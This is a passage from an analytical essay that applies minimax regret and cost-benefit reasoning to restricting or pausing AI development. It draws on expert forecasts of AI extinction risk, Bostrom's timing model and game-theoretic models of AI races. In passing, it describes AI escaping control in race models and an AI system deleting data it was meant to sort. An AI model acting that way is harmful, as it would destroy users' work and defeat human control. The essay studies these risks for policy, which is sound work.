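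The dependence on a few scenarios does carry over to AI. In a choice between proceeding with AI and restricting it, the largest regrets come from only two scenarios: the one in which restriction prevents the greatest loss, and the one in which it gives up the greatest benefit. Adding dozens of scenarios between them would make an analysis look more thorough without changing its result. The result depends on whether those two are credible enough to include, which is a general difficulty for worst-case rules.

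Species conservation resembles the AI case more closely, since the loss is permanent and its size is unknown. But Ciriacy-Wantrup expected that saving a species would usually be cheap, because a small surviving population is enough, and even saving the condor cost little by national standards. Restricting AI could mean giving up far more, so Palmini's qualification about the benefits forgone, which hardly matters for the condor, could determine whether the rule favors restricting AI.

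## Does the argument wrongly ignore probabilities?

Suppose scientists established that AI had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous. Restricting it would then give up an almost certain benefit of 10 units to avoid an expected loss of one ten-millionth of a unit. Minimax regret would still favour restriction, just as it would if the chance were one in two. The rule therefore ignores some of the most useful information a person can have when making a choice. It has the same fault in Savage's bet on the combustion engine, which it would settle by a coin toss.

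The argument for restricting AI includes a reply to this objection, because one of its premises is that nobody can credibly say how probable danger is. Someone who knew that the chance was one in a billion would have no reason to use minimax regret. Applying it to threats with no credible support would leave a person open to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts payment by threatening an enormous harm that is almost certainly invented. So the force of the objection depends on how much people know about the probability.

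### A hidden probability of 50%

The regrets in the basic table explain why minimax regret agrees there with expected value at a 50% probability of danger. If r is the probability that AI is dangerous, restricting has an expected regret of (1 − r) × 10 and proceeding has an expected regret of r × 90. Maximising expected value means choosing the smaller of the two, so it favours restriction when

r × 90 > (1 − r) × 10,

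which is true when r is above 10%. If r is 50%, the two probabilities cancel and the test becomes 90 > 10. That is the comparison minimax regret makes. People who follow the rule in this table act as if they thought danger had an even chance, without ever having to defend that figure.

If the benefit is B and the loss from extinction is L, expected value favours restriction when r is above B/L, and minimax regret favours it when B/L is below 50%. Ignoring probabilities therefore changes the recommendation only if B/L lies between r and 50%.

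Defenders of minimax regret can deny that the 50% is a belief. People who know nothing about two states sometimes give each an equal probability, but the result then depends on how they describe the states. If they split "dangerous" into three states, in which AI deceives its developers, criminals misuse it, or it fails by accident, equal probabilities raise the chance of danger to 75%. If restricting AI gains 60 when AI is dangerous and loses 100 when it is safe, the option with the higher expected value changes from proceeding to restricting. Minimax regret gives the same answer however finely people divide the danger, as long as the values stay the same.

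A third option can also make minimax regret and expected value more likely to agree. In the earlier example, minimax regret selected the safety rules, and expected value also selects them if the probability of danger is above about 2%. With that option available, someone who puts the probability at 5% would choose the same policy as someone who refuses to estimate it.

### What do the estimates say?

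From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the risk of global disasters. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had months to argue with one another and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

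The disagreement persisted when 22 people who differed about AI worked on the question together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

The survey that Bengio cites, with a median of 5%, is much larger. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5%. About 15% of those invited took part, so other kinds of bias are possible.

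Expert opinion also changes quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, while those surveyed in 2023 put the date at 2047. The review also warns that selection effects and question wording can change the answers substantially.

In the newest large set of forecasts, from May and June 2026, experts estimated the probability that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 2% in a slow scenario, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% in a rapid one, where AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

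*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates depend on who answers. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The two groups are not closely comparable, because the audience had chosen to attend and the event took place more than two years after the survey.

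| People asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
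| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

Estimates by well-known individuals differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists estimates from 0%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

None of these figures is quite the r in the regret table, which is the probability of extinction if humanity proceeds. The figures cover different outcomes, and some include disasters that humanity survives. Most also reflect the chance that governments will impose restrictions. A forecaster who expected governments to step in just in time could give a low figure and still think that proceeding without restrictions would be very dangerous.

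### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such estimates at all. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to do the same. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they can infer from thousands of small impacts how often large ones should occur, and use physics to calculate how much damage they would do. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. The remaining method is personal judgment,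 which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork presented in numbers.

A good record on other questions might make someone's guesses more credible, but it can't show that they judge very small risks well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it accurately, and the other never reports less than 1%, which exaggerates every smaller risk, sometimes enormously. It would take about 100 million forecasts to reliably identify the better forecaster under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

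They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring methods also give forecasters an unlimited penalty if they call an event impossible and it then happens, but only a small penalty for overestimating a risk.

All this supports the premise that nobody can credibly say how probable the danger is. It also weakens the objection to minimax regret, since a forecaster who puts the danger at one in a billion can't point to a track record, a theory or similar cases either. But Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, contrary to the minimax regret argument, that governments should refuse to restrict AI development, because a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can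 reject. They think governments should instead choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions, regardless of which mistake would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, the regret argument fails because its premise that restriction prevents extinction is false. But their claim is another judgment about the probability of unprecedented events.

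Two long-standing critics of environmental doom-mongering, writing in Breakthrough Journal, also distrust single-number estimates of the chance of doom. They recommend examining the specific ways AI might cause a catastrophe. This would also help anyone using minimax regret, who has to decide whether the dangerous state is credible enough to include.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that regulators routinely act on risks they can't calculate precisely, such as pandemics. He adds that a large share of existing law would be invalid if governments could never act on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

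Tokson also thinks people can estimate the probability of extinction by AI if they break it into parts. They would multiply the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals then conflict with ours, and the chance that the conflict ends in extinction. Each part has precedents. Machines already beat people at chess, one AI system that was supposed to sort data deleted it instead, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

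Breaking the question into parts shows where people disagree, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the answer. If each of the three probabilities could be from 10% to 90%, their product could be from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also says that a majority of AI experts give extinction or its equivalent a probability of at least 10%. In the 2023 survey, that was true for at most one version of the question.

AI Impacts defends the estimates more modestly. It argues that any decision about whether to regulate a technology depends on guesses about its benefits and harms, even if nobody writes them down, so the guesses of thousands of researchers may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. It still treats the estimates as rough and sees them mainly as a reason to study the danger more closely.

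### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability can hide how much a person doesn't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, they might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But they know of only one star among the six sides, so Belief, Lohn's term for how far the evidence supports a star, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could all have stars too, so Plausibility, his term for how far the evidence allows for a star, is 4/6. The gap between the two figures measures the person's ignorance.

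Lohn suggests that experts on AI divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C plus ignorance, and the corresponding probability is C/(C + N).

One study that Lohn cites found a 250-fold difference between a concerned group, which put the risk at 25%, and a sceptical group, which put it at 0.1%. The study did not ask about ignorance, so Lohn shows what the two groups might have had in mind:

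| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the two groups see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They disagree about how strong the evidence against it is and about how much they don't know. The reasons the real groups gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

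Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Lohn concedes that experts would still be putting numbers on things they can't measure. There is also no agreed way to combine their answers. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. One standard method gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

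### Minimax regret with a range of probabilities

As the discussion of Sunstein's objections showed, people who can rule out some probabilities can apply minimax regret to the range that remains. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, define this kind of regret for any number of states. The chooser lists every probability distribution over the states that the evidence allows, a list known as a credal set. For each distribution p, the expected regret of option c is

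[max over d of E_p(d)] − E_p(c),

where E_p(d) is the expected value of option d if p is correct. The chooser then selects the option whose largest expected regret, over all the distributions in the set, is smallest.

Partial knowledge of the probabilities can change the choice. In an example by Nakharutai and colleagues with five options and three states, ordinary minimax regret selects the second option, whose largest regret is 4. The fourth option's largest regret is 5, in the third state. But the chooser knows that the third state is no more likely than the first and has a probability of at most 30%. With these limits, the largest expected regret is 3 for the fourth option and still 4 for the second, so the fourth is now better.

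Suppose the evidence allows any probability of danger from 1% to 20%. With the usual benefit and loss, the results are:

| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 20% | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 9 | −10 | 10 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Restriction wins narrowly. If the top of the range were 18%, the largest expected regret of proceeding would be 8 and proceeding would win. The result is clearer when the safety rules are added, because their largest expected regret is about 1, compared with 9 for restricting completely and 17 for proceeding without them.

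The earlier test, whether the midpoint of the range is above 10%, can be extended to other stakes. For a range from l to u, the largest expected regret of proceeding is uL − B, and that of restricting is B − lL, provided that B/L lies within the range. Restriction therefore wins when

(l + u)/2 > B/L.

The hidden 50% is the midpoint of the range from 0% to 100%, which is all that someone with no information can offer.

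The same formula shows how bad extinction must be, compared with losing AI's benefits, for the rule to favour restriction:

| Range for the probability of danger | Where the range comes from | Extinction must be worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | Lower three-quarters of superforecasters, 2022 | 200 |
| 0.25% to 12% | Middle half of AI experts, 2022 | 16 |
| 0.12% to 20% | Sceptical and concerned groups in the collaboration | 9.9 |
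| 1% to 20% | Example above | 9.5 |
| 0.05% to 50.05% | Sceptical group in Lohn's example | 4 |
| 0% to 100% | No information | 2 |

These ranges are only illustrations. A quarter of the AI experts gave answers above 12%, and the truth may not lie between two groups' medians. Lohn also cautions that Belief and Plausibility are not always the lower and upper limits of a probability. Still, the row for Lohn's sceptical group oddly implies that people who put the risk at 0.1%, but admit that they lack half the relevant information, would favour restriction if extinction were more than four times as bad as losing AI's benefits. This is because the rule's result depends on what they can't exclude, and hardly at all on their best guess.

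A narrower range also lets people learn from evidence. If an AI passes a safety test that is right 99% of the time, someone who began with a range of 1% to 20% should now put the probability of danger between about 0.01% and 0.25%, and should proceed. Someone who began with 0% to 100% still has the same range, because the test can't change a probability of 0% or 100%. A new table drawn up with that range after the test still favours restriction, even though a plan made beforehand to proceed after a pass would have had a largest regret of only 0.9.

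So using a range answers the complaint about one in a billion, since anyone who can rule out higher probabilities can leave them out of the range. But someone still has to choose where the range ends, and that may be as contentious as choosing a single probability. In the example, moving the top of the range from 18% to 20% changed the result.

### Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis already support caution?

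Some economists and philosophers think that even governments that use expected value should spend far more on reducing the risk of extinction, so minimax regret may be unnecessary.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

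How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%. These figures include only the benefits to people alive today.

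Since nobody knows the correct inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or the spending achieves little. For example, it is best if the initial risk is 0.1% and everything else is as in the main case.

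Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case for the United States, covering nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

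They deliberately put no weight on the value of future generations. If governments counted the loss of every possible future person, they might have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that.

Both analyses depend on the kind of figures that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates needn't be accurate, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value. But their claim that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is also a judgment. Only about $10 billion of the cost is for AI, to fund research on safety and governance.

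Spending on safety is also different from restricting AI. Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks only how much they should spend to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner compare human welfare across scenarios in which AI takes control, and find that even a low risk of extinction justifies large investments in safety. If the risk cannot be eliminated, they often find it better not to build such AI at all. This second result can reverse if well-being can grow without limit as people become richer.

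So people can favour caution without using minimax regret, but cost-benefit analysis and minimax regret don't always agree. In Jones's main case, a person's remaining life is worth about 120 times a year's income. A programme that costs 1% of income a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's income, so it passes a cost-benefit test if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points on average. If the programme might also achieve nothing, minimax regret requires a reduction twice as large, about 0.17 points, but it is enough for the programme to achieve this in one credible state.

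| Possible effect of the programme | Average reduction in risk | Cost-benefit analysis | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of cutting the risk by 50 points, otherwise nothing | 0.05 points | Reject | Fund |
| 90% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points, otherwise nothing | 0.09 points | Fund | Reject |

Compared with expected value, minimax regret gives more weight to a long shot that might prevent a disaster, and less to a programme that would probably help a little. If people have good evidence for the 0.1% figure, they should use it and decline to fund the long shot. If the figure is only a guess, and they can't exclude a chance of 1% or 10%, minimax regret gives them a reason to fund it that a single expected-value calculation would not provide.

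## Does the rule also count the cost of holding AI back?

Most of the examples so far used 10 for AI's benefits and 100 for the loss from extinction. People who want to build advanced AI often expect far more from it, including cures for most diseases and much longer lives. Dominitz and Manski describe regret as the distance from the best achievable result, so missing a large benefit counts as much as suffering an equally large harm.

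Maximin has no such symmetry. If AI's benefits rose from 10 to 10 million, someone who followed maximin would still restrict it.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) uses "miracles" to mean extraordinary benefits that a technology has a small or unknown chance of bringing, and suggests that they may be a mirror image of worst cases. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, the legal scholar Rowell gives curing cancer as an example and points out that scholars have written a great deal about managing catastrophes but have no comparable literature on extreme benefits. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein says that if two options have similar downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, regulators should choose that one. Proceeding with AI and restricting it don't have similar downsides, so this principle doesn't decide between them, but it is a reason to include the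 best case in the table along with the worst.

### A very good future

Suppose that a future with safe advanced AI is worth 1,000, a future without it is worth 0 and extinction is worth −100. Humanity can build advanced AI now, ban it forever, or build it after a pause that lowers the value of the outcome by 10. Assume for now that if AI is dangerous, researchers will make it safe during the pause.

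| Option | Value if safe | Value if dangerous but solvable | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,000 | −100 | 0 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Pause, then build | 990 | 990 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret selects the pause by a wide margin. A permanent ban has almost as much regret as proceeding, because either could deprive humanity of nearly all of a very good future. A permanent ban might count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, since it could permanently destroy most of humanity's potential.

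If a pause were impossible, the rule would select proceeding. The best option in the dangerous state would then be a ban, worth 0, so the largest regret of proceeding would be 100, compared with 1,000 for the ban. People who expect this much from AI can therefore use minimax regret to argue for a pause, but not for a permanent ban.

### What if the pause doesn't solve the problem?

Nobody knows how long a pause would have to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for a long halt and says that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

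Suppose the pause has only some chance of making a dangerous AI safe, and humanity builds the AI afterwards in any case. If that chance is s, pausing is worth 990s − 110(1 − s) in the dangerous state. The largest regrets are:

| Chance that the pause works | Proceed | Ban | Pause, then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,090 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 540 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5% | 100 | 1,000 | 55 |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 110 |

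The rule selects the pause whenever the pause has more than about a 0.9% chance of working, which is hardly cautious. If the chance is 5% and AI is dangerous, people who followed the rule would pause and then build something with a 95% chance of killing everyone. This is because, with these values, the loss from missing the good future is ten times the loss from going from a world without AI to extinction. If extinction were worth −10,000 instead of −100, the largest regret for a pause with a 5% chance of working would be about 9,500, and the rule would select the ban.

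People could also pause and then build AI only if research has shown that it is safe. When AI's benefits were worth 10, this plan's largest regret was 10. With the larger benefits, its largest regret is 1,010, because AI might be safe without anyone ever managing to show it. People would then miss out on those benefits, as they would under a ban.

The pause might also become permanent by accident. If there is a chance h that governments never lift it, the regret of pausing in the safe state is 10 + 1,000h. The regret of proceeding in the dangerous state falls to 1,090 − 1,000h, because the pause is now worth less. The rule still selects the pause if h is below 54%.

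A short pause could lose fairly little, so a loss of 10 out of 1,000 may not be too low an estimate. In Gan's model, if safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, the plan that loses the least while keeping both promises about risk and delay begins with 7.5 months devoted entirely to safety research. Under that plan, customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services. That figure doesn't include people who die while waiting for better medicine.

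### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about those deaths. Bostrom asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

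His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

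which is true when x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People might do better to wait while researchers make the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die at the present rate. Roughly speaking, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research would save more people than would die that year and miss a successful launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best delays:

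| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when the risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. A long delay is unnecessary if progress is fast and often pointless if it is very slow.

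Some of these results depend on how people value their future. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch at once. That changes to never launching if people discount future years by 3% a year, and back to launching at once if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now.

In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have a launch-ready system to test. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes. Computing power could also build up during a pause and lead to a sudden, more dangerous jump in AI's abilities when the pause ended.

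### A regret version of the timing model

Bostrom maximises expected value, so he needs a probability of catastrophe and a rate of safety progress. Someone minimising maximum regret would instead need to list the credible values of both and work out the best delay for each combination.

When the only options are to launch AI now or never, Bostrom's figures imply that never launching deprives each person of 1,360 years of life if the launch would have succeeded, while launching deprives each person of 40 years if it kills everyone. For people who accept these figures and count only those alive today, minimax regret therefore favors launching over a permanent ban, even if a catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

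Delays change the result, as they did in the earlier table. Suppose everyone agrees that the initial risk is 50%, but nobody knows whether safety research will remove 0%, 10% or 50% of the remaining risk each year. Using Bostrom's formula for life expectancy, the regrets in years of life per person are:

| Option | No progress | 10% a year | 50% a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 210 | 531 | 531 |
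| Wait 4 years | 63 | 55 | 0 | 63 |
| Wait 10 years | 146 | 1 | 132 | 146 |
| Never launch | 660 | 870 | 1,191 | 1,191 |

Waiting four years is the best of these options, because it is never far from the best delay. If people can choose any delay, the one with the smallest maximum regret is about 3.8 years, but this depends on which risks they consider credible. Adding an initial risk of 1% shortens the delay to just under three years, and adding a risk of 99% as well lengthens it to about six.

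### Whose losses count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about them. He adds that most people wouldn't accept even a small risk of human extinction in exchange for a very long life, because they care about their descendants and humanity's survival as well as their own health. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

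The simple model treats extinction as only a large number of deaths. In this model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Many people would find both unacceptable, but only the first could end humanity. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality.

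Bostrom replies there that he doesn't hold this view of ethics, all things considered, and is working out what follows from one part of a more complicated view. He also argues that governments do far more for their current citizens than for all the people who might ever live.

Counting future generations, like using the low discount rates discussed earlier, favours a pause over both proceeding and a permanent ban. If humanity could survive for a million years and each year is equally valuable, a ten-year delay loses at most 0.001% of the total value. Bostrom cites his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they reduce existential risk. But about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause at the present rate, and AI might have saved many of them.

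### Other threats to humanity

A pause would also leave humanity without AI's help against other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares this loss with the benefit of more time for safety research. Its guesses are that launching superintelligence in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

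Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, and nuclear war adds roughly 0.001. If these were the only other threats, people should obviously wait to build superintelligence. The strongest argument for building it sooner is the danger from other new technologies, especially synthetic biology, which might one day allow almost anyone to cause a catastrophe. On these estimates, building superintelligence sooner would reduce the total risk only if each year without it added more than about one percentage point of risk from other sources.

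To compare these dangers by regret, return to the table in which the good future is worth 1,000, and suppose two states are credible. In one, AI is dangerous and has a chance p of causing extinction if humanity proceeds, but the pause makes it safe. In the other, AI is safe, but another technology has a chance v of causing extinction during the pause, which AI would have prevented. The regret of proceeding is 1,100p − 10 in the first state, and the regret of pausing is 1,100v + 10 in the second. The rule selects the pause when

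p − v > 1.8 percentage points.

For example, if p is 10% and v is 1%, the largest regrets are 100 for proceeding and 21 for pausing. If p is 2%, the regrets are 12 and 21, so the rule selects proceeding. Advocates of caution can reply that a pause lasts only a few years, so v is probably small even if new technologies are very dangerous over a century. Governments can also restrict dangerous biology or prepare for pandemics without superintelligence.

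However, AI itself may increase v. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superintelligence could help people make new biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. The late pause he prefers would expose the world to such systems for longer, while an earlier pause might prevent anyone from building them.

### Rivals who keep building

The analysis so far has treated humanity as a single chooser, but real countries have rivals. Each column in the table is a state of the world, which has to be independent of the chooser's decision, as an asteroid's course is independent of whether people build a rocket. "The rival keeps building" can't be a column, because a rival may pause in response to the other country's pause.

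*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this with two countries that each decide whether to race or pause. A country that pauses takes time to make its AI completely safe and may still finish first. Racing improves a country's chance of finishing first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and harms both countries. Finishing first safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a loss of control is worth −C.

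Suppose the countries are equally capable and C is 2. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. A country that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance. With little uncertainty about how capability translates into victory, the model gives these expected values:

| Country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
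| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

A country that treated its rival's choice as a state of nature would race, because racing has the smaller maximum regret. Its rival would reason the same way, so both would race and each would get 0.13. If both paused, each would get 0.50, and neither could gain by breaking the pause. Two countries that each apply minimax regret can therefore end up in a race that both would be better off avoiding.

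How bad a loss of control would be determines which outcomes are stable. For equally matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas in Roussel and colleagues give:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle range, each country wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. When C is above 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival races, because joining the race would add too much danger. If losing the race is less disastrous, so that the loser keeps 0.3 instead of 0, a mutual pause becomes stable when C is above about 0.8.

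An unequal race can be harder to stop. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both countries make the same choice, it would gain nothing by breaking a mutual pause. But the trailing country would break the pause unless C were above about 3.7, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

These results counter the claim that self-interest always forces countries to race, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. They think there may soon be more, because experts, governments and the public have become more worried about AI since 2023. Their model has only two countries, each of which chooses once, and it assumes that a pause removes all the danger. If a pause removed only some of it, the case for a mutual pause would be weaker.

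A leading country may be able to pause alone for a while. Gan cites AI Futures Project estimates that the leader is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A short pause might therefore use up much of the leader's advantage without letting the rival win. A longer pause would probably need an agreement, and its success would depend on what each side could observe.

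In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem for two companies that can stop at any time. Once the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop only if the other does too. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends by a definite point, because a company that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop as well. If they find out too slowly, or if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop, both may keep racing until there is a disaster.

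Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. With moderate trust, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, when both would otherwise have stopped immediately. If detection is faster still, both stop immediately again, because a company that keeps going can no longer gain much before its rival finds out.

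## Does the argument prove too much?

Very little in the regret argument is specific to AI. It also applies to other activities that would do some good but might kill everyone, if there is no credible estimate of the probability that they would. For example, a particle collider might create something that destroys the Earth, a radio message to another star might attract a hostile civilisation, and a biologist studying obscure microbes might find one that kills everybody.

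The potential benefits of these activities are also smaller than AI's, so giving them up would bring less regret. Suppose a new collider is worth 0.1, on the scale where AI's benefits are worth 10 and extinction is a loss of 100. The largest regret from cancelling it is 0.1, and the largest regret from running it is 99.9. If the conceivable extinction of humanity is enough to justify restricting AI, it is more than enough to justify cancelling the collider. Most people would find that absurd, which suggests that something is wrong with the argument.

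### How physicists answered the fears about colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). A committee of physicists examined three feared disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The machine might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards and destroy everything. Or it might create a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing an extra kind of quark (quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons). A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract atomic nuclei and convert them until it consumed the Earth. The committee concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" all three.

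Some of the best evidence came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space whose collisions resemble those in a collider. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, later built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated how often cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its planned life. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least as much energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

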